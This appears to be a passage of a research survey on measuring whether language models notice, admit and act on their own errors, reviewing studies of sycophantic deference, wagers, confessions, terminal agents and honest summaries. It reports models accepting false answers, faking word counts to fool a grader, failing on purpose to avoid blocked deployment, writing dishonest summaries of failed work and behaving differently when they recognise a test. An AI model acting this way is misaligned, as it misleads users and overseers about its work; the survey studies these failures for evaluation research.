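| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged wrong before the reveal | 40% | 40% |
| True value accepted after a wrong answer | 98% | 92% |
| First wrong step correctly named | 60% | 60% |
| False value accepted after a right answer | 88% | 12% |
| Error "found" in correct working | 85% | 10% |

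A accepts a true value only 10 percentage points more often than a false one, while the gap for B is 80 points. A would still look slightly better than B if the test revealed only true values. A also invents a mistake in most of its correct solutions when the tester implies there is one. After the reveal, both models can locate many real errors, including some they missed before.

Deferring to the stated answer is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and answer keys are right 99% of the time. If they disagree and one of them is right, there is a 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, chance that the model is right. A model that can't check should then trust the key. In the arithmetic task, the model can check the stated value with twelve short calculations, so accepting a false one is harder to excuse. The tester can make checking clearly worthwhile by saying that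 the stated value may be wrong.

### Bare challenges and other speakers

Some dialogues should replace the reveal with a *bare challenge*, a question such as "Are you sure?" that expresses doubt but gives no information about the answer. If a model changes its answer as often after a bare challenge as after a reveal, it is probably reacting to the doubt rather than to the revealed answer.

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, ran such challenges on a large scale. They gave five models 2,511 maths word problems with a definite answer and 2,600 without one. They then continued each dialogue in three ways. One reply was "Are you sure?", another asked whether the model was sure that its specific answer was correct, and the last was "Shouldn't it be 36?" The number 36 was not the right answer to any of the problems. The results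 for the answerable problems, across all three challenges, were:

| Model | Accuracy before the challenge | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's outputs | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |

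The Llama model corrected the largest share of its errors, but it also abandoned between 31% and 43% of its right answers. Models of this kind did very well on Tsui's planted errors, but that test contained no right answers to abandon. Some of their success may therefore have come from a general tendency to change answers.

The table's figures warrant some caution. Claude's correction rates are consistent with a total of 51 wrong answers, so each rate probably represents between six and 12 corrections. The table's rates also imply that the Llama and Mistral models had an average accuracy of about 62% and at least 65% after the challenges, but an appendix gives 37% and 40%.

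Lachenmaier and colleagues describe Claude as second-guessing itself excessively because of its responses to the unanswerable problems, where the correct response is that there is no definite answer. After "Shouldn't it be 36?", Claude gave 36 as its answer 1,127 times. The description hardly fits the answerable problems, where Claude kept 98% of its right answers. A suggestion may be more persuasive when the model has no answer of its own. If so, false reveals on arithmetic will understate how often a model defers to a suggestion on vaguer questions.

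The number 36 was also implausible for some of the problems, so a model could reject it without redoing the calculation. A wrong answer that results from a likely mistake is a harder test.

Continuing the same dialogue in several ways is a method worth copying. The tester can save each conversation after the verdict, then reveal the correct answer in one copy, present a wrong answer as correct in another, and challenge the model without giving an answer in a third. Every comparison then uses the same original answers, which gives the advantages of a paired design.

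Another control changes the stated author of the answer. The tester shows the twelve lines in a new conversation, attributes them to another model, and asks for the same verdict. If the model detects more errors this way, it may be more lenient towards its own work, as in Tsui's experiments. The tester should also show the lines in a new conversation as the model's own work, because the new conversation alone could account for the difference.

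### Replacing the stated confidence with a wager

A model faces no penalty for stating 95% confidence when it is unsure. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post about designing benchmarks, zxsimon objects that stated confidence may be a by-product of training, and that a model may not act on it even if it is accurate. The alternative is to offer the model bets and infer its confidence from its choices.

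Suppose a bet on the model's own answer wins *a* points if the answer is right and loses *b* points if it is wrong. If the model thinks that its answer is right with probability *p*, the bet is worth taking when *pa* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*, or

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

A bet that wins one point or loses one is worth taking if the model is more than 50% confident of winning. If the bet wins one point or loses three, the threshold is 75%, and if it wins one or loses nine, the threshold is 90%. A model that takes the first two bets and refuses the third is implied to be between 75% and 90% confident.

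The tester can also get an exact figure from one wager. The model chooses a stake *s* between 0 and 1, gains 2*s* − *s*² if its answer is right, and loses *s*² if it is wrong. Its expected gain is

*p*(2*s* − *s*²) − (1 − *p*)*s*² = 2*ps* − *s*²

which is largest when *s* = *p*. A model that is 70% confident expects to gain 0.49 points by staking 0.7, but only 0.40 by staking everything.

Both methods assume that the model interprets the bet correctly and acts to maximise its expected points, regardless of risk. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), three models gave fair betting odds for their own answers to questions about cause and effect. With a short prompt, GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 in 81% of cases, which implies a 50% chance that the answer was correct. For the other two models, the odds had no significant association with accuracy or stated confidence.

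Better evidence for wagers comes from Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*. Three models predicted whether each of six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly, and staked between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction. Larger stakes went with more accurate predictions:

| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
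| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The bets paid even odds, so a model that ignored risk would have staked as much as its budget allowed on its surest predictions. Most stakes were much smaller than the maximum, and this caution made their size informative. But a tester can't convert a stake into a probability without knowing how cautious the model is.

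Todasco also asked for predictions about other models. The bettors saw the question and a short description of each model but not the answers, so they could do well by recognising hard questions and weak models, which isn't self-critique. To test whether wagers work for a model's own answers, a tester could collect stakes in half of the dialogues and stated confidence in the other half, then compare how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

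### When models resist correct feedback

A model may also fail to use a true correction. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error, with access to the correct answer and, for some datasets, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from this feedback, but intermediate steps could remain, so the reveal was partial.

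With this feedback, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, which is 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But the models' accuracy levelled off below what the researchers estimated it would have been if the models had used all the good feedback. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to one or two wrong options instead of trying the others.

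OpenAI's o4-mini classified the causes of failure on questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 still hadn't solved after ten attempts. Depending on the dataset, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of the failures to resistance to clear and accurate feedback, and most of the others to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

Some of these failures may reflect inability rather than "resistance." In one task, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers under the rules of base 16, and none got more than 20% right even after ten attempts. A model might accept all the feedback and still be unable to do the multiplication. The reveal design separates the two by testing whether the model accepts the correct value before giving it anything difficult to do.

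Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only on wrong answers, and all of it was meant to be correct. A model that accepted all feedback would show no resistance in their test, but it would also give in to Wang, Yue and Sun's misguided user. Both groups also tested whether confidence was linked to how models responded, but they estimated confidence instead of asking the models for it. Jiang and colleagues used the probability of the words in the first answer and found no significant link with later accuracy on ordinary five-digit multiplication. Wang and colleagues used agreement between repeated attempts and found a weak link. Neither result shows whether a model is harder to correct when it states that it is 95% confident. The second and third turns of the reveal design would measure this directly.

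A test of feedback also needs a baseline without feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a large and a small model improve flawed responses, with and without a user's comment on what was wrong. On 1,000 natural examples, the comment raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. The comment therefore accounted for about a fifth of the large model's successes with feedback and about half of the small model's.

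### Feedback on evidence instead of answers

A tester can give the model evidence from which it could discover its own mistake, without revealing the answer. *TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a code-breaking game. The model has to find a three-digit code by proposing codes and testing them with several "verifiers". Each verifier checks one hidden rule, such as whether the second digit equals the third, and returns only "pass" or "fail". The program has every hidden rule, so it can score the model's intermediate conclusions as well as its final code.

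OpenAI's o4-mini found the code in 81.5% of the standard games, the best result of any model. Five people who had never played before averaged 96%. The researchers also checked whether each model later corrected its first wrong conclusion about a verifier. These errors persisted in 53.0% of cases for o4-mini, the lowest rate, and 99.1% for a small Qwen model, the highest.

Models did not repeat most of the persistent errors after seeing new evidence. With DeepSeek R1, 93.1% of the first errors persisted, but in 86.1% of cases the model never stated another conclusion about that verifier. It may have abandoned the conclusion without saying so, or the program that extracted conclusions may have missed a correction, since it missed 13.7% of the conclusions in a manual check. The diagnosis turn in the reveal design avoids this uncertainty by requiring the model to name a step.

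When a program can't compute each step of a task, human corrections can serve as the standard. For *MAGIC*, Wu, Seoh and colleagues collected step-by-step reasoning by vision-language models about photographs. Annotators marked the wrong steps and rewrote them, producing about 2,700 corrections. In the self-correction test, the researchers began a model's reply with reasoning that ended at a wrong step, then let the model continue. Another language model judged whether the continuation contained the annotators' correction. The tested model never saw that correction, so the test uses planted errors but doesn't reveal the correct answer.

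The five models tested this way corrected between 26.0% and 46.9% of the errors. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate rose from 35.0% for the smallest model to 46.9% for the largest. A model that drops the false claim and reaches the right answer without stating the correction gets no credit. A diagnosis turn could use the same human corrections as its answer key, which would extend the reveal design beyond arithmetic.

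### What the fresh task can show

The last turn tests whether the model does better after being shown its mistake. A right answer on one new list proves little, since the model gets many lists right anyway. The tester has to compare average accuracy on the new lists after a true reveal with average accuracy after a bare challenge. For a model that gets half of its lists right, detecting a rise to 55% with 80% power would take about 1,560 dialogues in each condition.

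The model might have improved even without the diagnosis. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) argues that models can learn from mistakes in their prompt without an explanation of what went wrong. A tester can check this by leaving the diagnosis turn out of some dialogues. The paper also has a prompt that asks the model to apply what it has learned by rating another answer as wrong or correct. Using this prompt as the fifth turn would test whether the reveal improves error detection rather than calculation.

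Models can adjust their predictions when they see results. After each round of 25 questions, the predictors in Todasco's experiment learned which of the six models had been right. Over four rounds, their accuracy rose from 75.3% to 87.2% with betting and from 79.4% to 82.3% without it. Todasco concludes that betting made the models learn faster, but accuracy with betting also started 4.1 points lower, which accounts for nearly half of the difference in improvement.

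The results in that experiment showed which models were weak at which kinds of question, which was useful for the next round. A model learns much less from a single arithmetic mistake. It might take more care with negative numbers, or it might only become less confident. Lower confidence is an improvement if the model had been overconfident, but the tester should also check whether the model still gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

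### Limits of the design

Each turn affects the ones after it. A model that has said it is 95% sure may defend its answer more firmly than one that never gave a verdict, and a model that has accepted a false value may do worse on the next list. Skipping the verdict in some dialogues would show how much it affects later turns. Results from the fresh task should be kept separate for each kind of reveal. Asking for the first wrong step implies that there is one, so the model needs an explicit option to say that every step is right.

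The dialogue also looks like a test, since few users ask for twelve sums, a verdict, a confidence estimate and a diagnosis in a row. Models may check their work more carefully when they recognise an evaluation, and they are often good at recognising one. Li and colleagues compared models with engineers, doctoral students and high-school students on 13 abilities. The median model beat the human groups only at judging whether a text came from an evaluation, from training or from ordinary use. A tester can make the reveal more natural by having a user mention that a spreadsheet gives 63, though the list of operations will still look artificial.

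Finally, the turns of one dialogue are not independent observations, because they all concern the same answer and a model that defers once will probably defer again. Putting ten lists and ten reveals into one long conversation saves money, but by the third list the model can predict that a reveal will follow and may have learned whether the tester tells the truth. The ten lists then form a cluster and may provide little more information than one list.

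## Detecting, admitting and acting on errors in real work

Self-critique benchmarks prompt the model for a judgment, but in real work an agent usually has to decide for itself whether to check its work, how to check it and what to tell the user. An error can go uncorrected because the agent doesn't notice it, notices it but doesn't mention it, or mentions it but carries on anyway. A self-critique score is much more useful if it predicts how often models fail in each of these ways.

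### Checking at the command line

*Terminal agents* carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer and reading the output. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten agents three times on each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1. Every task has an official test that the agent never sees, so the agent has to devise its own checks, such as running a program it has just written.

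The official test shows whether the final solution works. But the agent may have rewritten its solution since it first checked it, so the researchers reconstructed the first complete solution from each run:

1. Three language models read the record of the run and identify the command after which the agent first had a complete solution, meaning one that it could have submitted.
2. The researchers start the task afresh and replay the agent's commands up to that point.
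3. The official test establishes whether this first solution is right.
4. The three language models also classify the agent's first round of checks, which exposed an error, found none or gave no usable result.
5. The official test of the final solution shows whether the agent repaired the error.

In one task, the agent, GLM-5.2, had to finish a computer-checkable proof that the order of addition doesn't matter. It wrote a full proof and compiled it, and the compiler reported an error in line 13. GLM-5.2 traced the error to a step it had applied in the wrong direction, rewrote that part, compiled the proof again and stopped. The replay confirmed that the first proof was wrong, so this run counts as a detected and repaired error.

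The agents reached a complete solution in 2,562 of 2,669 runs, and the researchers successfully replayed 2,498 of these:

| | Average of ten agents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98.1–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the checks exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Alarms that were right | 92.65% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Right solutions that passed | 90.25% | 86.8–93.1% |
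| Passed solutions that were right | 51.52% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 23.7–75.7% |

The agents almost always checked a finished solution, although their standard prompt didn't tell them to. But Luo and colleagues count any check, even listing a folder to see whether a file exists. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes less careful work in everyday use. The article covers Anthropic's June 2026 *system card*, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. According to the article, the card draws on 886 sessions of internal use, in which Claude Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The two findings are compatible, since an agent can check something in nearly every run and still skip the check that would have exposed the error.

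Of the first solutions that passed the agent's own checks, 51.5% were right, compared with 31.9% of all first solutions. Passing is therefore some evidence that a solution is right, but almost half of those that passed were wrong.

Alarms were much more reliable, but mainly because about two thirds of the first solutions were wrong. The made-up model in the scoring section had almost the same detection and false alarm rates but made far fewer errors, so only 40% of its alarms were right. As first solutions improve, alarms will become less trustworthy unless the checks improve too.

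Even so, the agents' work after their first complete solution raised their average accuracy by 25.4 points, to 57.3%, and every agent gained at least 14.6 points. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reviewing answers lowered accuracy. The terminal agents had the advantage of outside feedback from the computer, such as compiler error messages, and of starting from low accuracy, where revision is more likely to help.

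The detection rate of 61.43% may overstate how often the agents noticed their errors. Under their instructions, the judges count an error as exposed if the output of a check contradicts the task, "even when the agent initially fails to notice it". The agents may therefore have overlooked some of the unrepaired errors even though a check had exposed them.

In another way, the rate may be too harsh. The judges agreed unanimously on which solution was the first complete one in only 74.3% of runs, and the researchers settled most of the rest by majority vote. If the chosen point is too early, unfinished work counts as an error that the agent missed. The published rates imply that fixing errors exposed in the first round produced only about 18 or 19 of the 25.4 points gained, so the agents must also have fixed many solutions in which that round had exposed nothing. Some of these were probably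 just unfinished.

The more successful agents detected a smaller share of their errors, as these six of the ten show:

| Model | First solution right | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 71.5% | 25.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
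| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

This probably doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is worse at checking than a model with 9 billion parameters. A weak agent's errors may be easy to notice, such as a program that crashes the first time it runs, while a strong agent's remaining errors are more likely to be subtle. Comparing the agents on tasks they all first got wrong would help separate the two explanations. Small differences in the table also mean little, because each detection rate comes from roughly 130 to 205 wrong solutions, many of them to the same tasks.

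Luo and colleagues then tried to teach three Qwen3.5 models to check their work better. Each model worked until it had a complete solution, and the stronger GLM-5.2 took over to check and repair the solution. The researchers trained each model on GLM-5.2's successful continuations. Accuracy rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points, 4.5 to 8.6 points more than when the models learned from runs GLM-5.2 had done from start to finish.

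In a separate comparison, the smallest student reached 33.3% accuracy when the teacher had corrected the student's solutions and 29.2% when the teacher had corrected its own. This fits Wu, Kapur and colleagues' finding that practice on planted errors carried over poorly to natural ones. The students' first solutions also became more accurate, by 5.5 points on average, so not all of the improvement came from better checking.

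Open-ended work has no equivalent of a compiler to report mistakes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November 2026 system card on teams that used Claude Mythos 5.2 for scientific problems. The model was useful for reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work. An arithmetic self-critique test would not reveal this weakness.

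### Taking back an answer

A language model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", but may correctly answer Chicago when asked separately where Clinton was born. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected wrong answers of this kind from three small open models, keeping only those that the model contradicted when answering separate questions about the person. They then put each wrong answer at the start of the model's reply, let the model continue, and had a larger model judge whether the original model retracted the answer.

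The models rarely did:

| Model | Retracted: people with a given birthplace and profession | Retracted: children of a given parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

Yang and Jia's further experiments suggest that when these models failed to retract a wrong answer, they internally represented it as right, although they had seemed to recognize the error. Yang and Jia trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate right from wrong answers to other trivia questions. On the new answers, it classified wrong answers as right if the model had kept them, and classified retracted answers as wrong whether or not they were.

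So when a model gives such an answer, it may internally represent the answer as true, even though it can produce the contradicting fact when asked for it. The error would then be mostly a failure to notice the contradiction. The probe is indirect evidence, though, because it was trained on wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo and may respond to how plausible an answer is.

When Yang and Jia shifted the activations towards "wrong", the models retracted more than 70% of all answers, and when they shifted them towards "right", the models retracted almost none. The shift worked partly by changing whether the model kept writing after its answer. On the birthplace questions, Llama stopped straight after its answer 74% of the time. Adding "is" after the answer prevented this, and Llama then retracted 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%.

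This resembles the effect of "Wait" in Tsui's experiments, but was less dependable. Adding "is" made almost no difference on the questions about parents. When Yang and Jia combined it with the shift towards "wrong", Llama retracted 97% of its wrong birthplace answers, but only half of its retractions were justified. The shift made the model retract many more answers without making it better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary training on examples worked better, since the model then retracted more of its wrong answers and still kept its right ones.

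### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that OpenAI trained to report its own failures. When a system message requests it, the model writes a second output, called a *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties.

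A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that has cheated on a task therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

One user asked for a letter with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't easily count the words, so it wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences, which made the letter look correct. In its confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong.

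On evaluations designed to make the model misbehave, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not only those in which the model misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour.

OpenAI also trained a model on similar word-count tasks with a grader that was bad at counting. The model's answers fooled this grader more and more often, but its confessions, which the same grader scored, became more accurate until the model admitted nearly every failure. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward, because a grader can verify a model's account of how it cheated more easily than it can find every problem in the original answer.

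It is less clear that the training makes models more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions when they looked at the failures from before the training. The evaluations gave the model reasons to misbehave, but not necessarily a reason to lie about it afterwards. So the training may mostly have made the confessions more thorough.

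Barak and colleagues' comparison of confessions before and after training fits this explanation. When the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often listed a failed objective instead of writing that it was unsure whether it had. The word-count experiment is better evidence of honesty, because that model did learn to mislead its grader. But OpenAI did not repeat the experiment without confession training, so the confessions might have been accurate anyway. A more convincing test would start with a model that gives false confessions and measure whether the training stops them.

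Scoring a confession also requires deciding how much it has to admit. In one evaluation, the model had read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. Its confessions in this evaluation seemed to get worse with training. In most of these cases, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not explicitly say why.

Confessions are least useful for errors that the model hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all missing confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what the report asks about but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. In many of their tests, a monitor that read the model's reasoning did better than one that read its confession.

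### Honest summaries of failed work

A simpler way to test whether a model admits errors is to have it summarise a coding session in which tests failed and some features were never written. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June 2026 system card reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in this test 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. All three models have newer successors.

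Opus 4.8 is also one of the terminal agents. In one test it nearly always reported failures that were part of the session it had to summarise, but in the other its own checks missed 42% of its wrong solutions. A user of such a model can trust that its summary isn't hiding known failures, but not that the work is correct.

Like Self-Correction Bench, the summary test can't measure false alarms, because every session contains failures.

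Models may also write more honest summaries when they recognise a test. The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes an audit of the model's behaviour in simulated situations. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card contains almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The audit is separate from the summary test, but the same doubt applies to any low rate of dishonesty measured in artificial sessions.

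### Acting on known weaknesses

The terminal agents left about half of the errors that their checks exposed unrepaired. This doesn't show how often they ignored an error, because they may have tried to fix some and failed. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) more directly tested the decision to act.

Wang first gave 16 models 5,000 questions in eight subjects, and called a subject weak for a model if its accuracy there was below its own median. The models then did up to 597 tasks, each with two parts that drew on different subjects. In the main versions of the test, they could answer a part themselves, use a tool or pass it on for review. The *confident failure rate* is the share of parts in weak subjects that the model answered by itself and got wrong:

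| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its abilities | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| A separate program uses the scores to decide what to pass on | 14.3% |

Giving the models their scores made no difference. Adding an instruction helped significantly, but the models still failed in about half of cases. Wang concludes that developers should measure a model's abilities from outside and build the limits into the system, because models don't reliably act on information about their own abilities.

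The comparison between the first three conditions supports the second half of this conclusion. The large drop in the fourth is less impressive, because a part that the program passes on can't count as a confident failure, even if the recipient gets it wrong. Wang also measured the whole system's success rate, which rose from 37.3% to 47.5% when the recipient solved only 50.2% of the parts passed on. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than a 76% fall in confident failures suggests. The program also passed on many parts unnecessarily, since the models would have got 38.7% of them right.

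Twenty people did the same tasks without a single confident failure. But they had answered nearly all of the earlier questions correctly, so they had almost no weak subjects, and their result shows little about how people handle their limits.

MIRROR tests whether a model acts on general knowledge of its weaknesses, not on an error it has found. A model with 45% accuracy in a subject may still answer a question in that subject because it is confident about that particular answer. To test whether a model acts on errors it has detected, Wang would have to record the model's verdict on each of its answers and then check whether it submitted the ones it had judged wrong.

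### Judging real work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The tasks come from a collection in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) that includes graphic design and research project planning. Graders applied the standard Epoch expects of its own staff, and no model met it on any task.

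Hong found that in research tasks the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. These habits are related, because a model that can't tell its draft is worse than a person's is unlikely to revise it. The lack of revision looks like a failure to act on errors, but it is a failure to detect them.

This preference may be an instance of the own-error effect, with models favouring work because it is theirs. Or models may share preferences that differ from Epoch's, such as for longer or more polished text. A crossed comparison could distinguish these explanations. If GPT-6.2 Astra also prefers Claude Fable 5.2's draft to the human one, the preference doesn't depend on authorship.

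Hong's results are also a reason for caution about benchmark scores in general, because the six models that fell short include the top two on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the leaders at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on tasks from the collection.

### What would validate a benchmark

To validate a self-critique benchmark, a researcher would score many models on it and then measure how often the same models notice, report and act on their errors in separate tasks. The benchmark scores should predict this behaviour better than the models' accuracy does. Otherwise, the researcher could use an ordinary benchmark.

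None of the studies in this section shows that a self-critique score does this. Across the ten agents, Luo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the share of detected errors that were repaired and final accuracy. But both figures come from the same runs, and every repair raises final accuracy, so a strong correlation was likely. Stronger models are also better at both solving tasks and repairing solutions.

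In the per-model figures, the correlation between detection rate and final accuracy is −0.92, so choosing an agent for its high detection rate would have meant picking one of the least accurate. Six of the ten agents are Qwen models, so they are not ten independent cases, but the negative correlation fits the explanation that better models leave subtler errors. For the same reason, a benchmark that tests each model on its own natural errors could rank better models lower.

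Wang tested whether the "MIRROR gap" predicts confident failures, in an analysis registered in advance. It did not once accuracy was taken into account (partial correlation −0.044, p = 0.557). This is weaker evidence against self-critique scores than it seems. The gap is the difference between a model's accuracy when it answers normally and its accuracy when it also bets points on its answer. Wang interprets the gap as overconfidence, but the calculation ignores the size of the bets, so it mainly measures how much the question format affects accuracy.

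A model that detects errors well may still not admit them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score in Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, and it also wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time. A single model can't establish a correlation, but this result is a reason to validate a benchmark separately for noticing, admitting and acting on errors.

Such a study needs many models. To have an 80% chance of finding a true correlation of 0.7, a researcher needs about 14 of them, if the scores are exact. Scores that come from few errors are far from exact. If half of the variation between models' benchmark scores is chance, the expected correlation falls to

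0.7 × √0.5 ≈ 0.5

and the researcher needs about 30 models. Several versions of the same model would not count as separate cases, because they probably share many of the same weaknesses.
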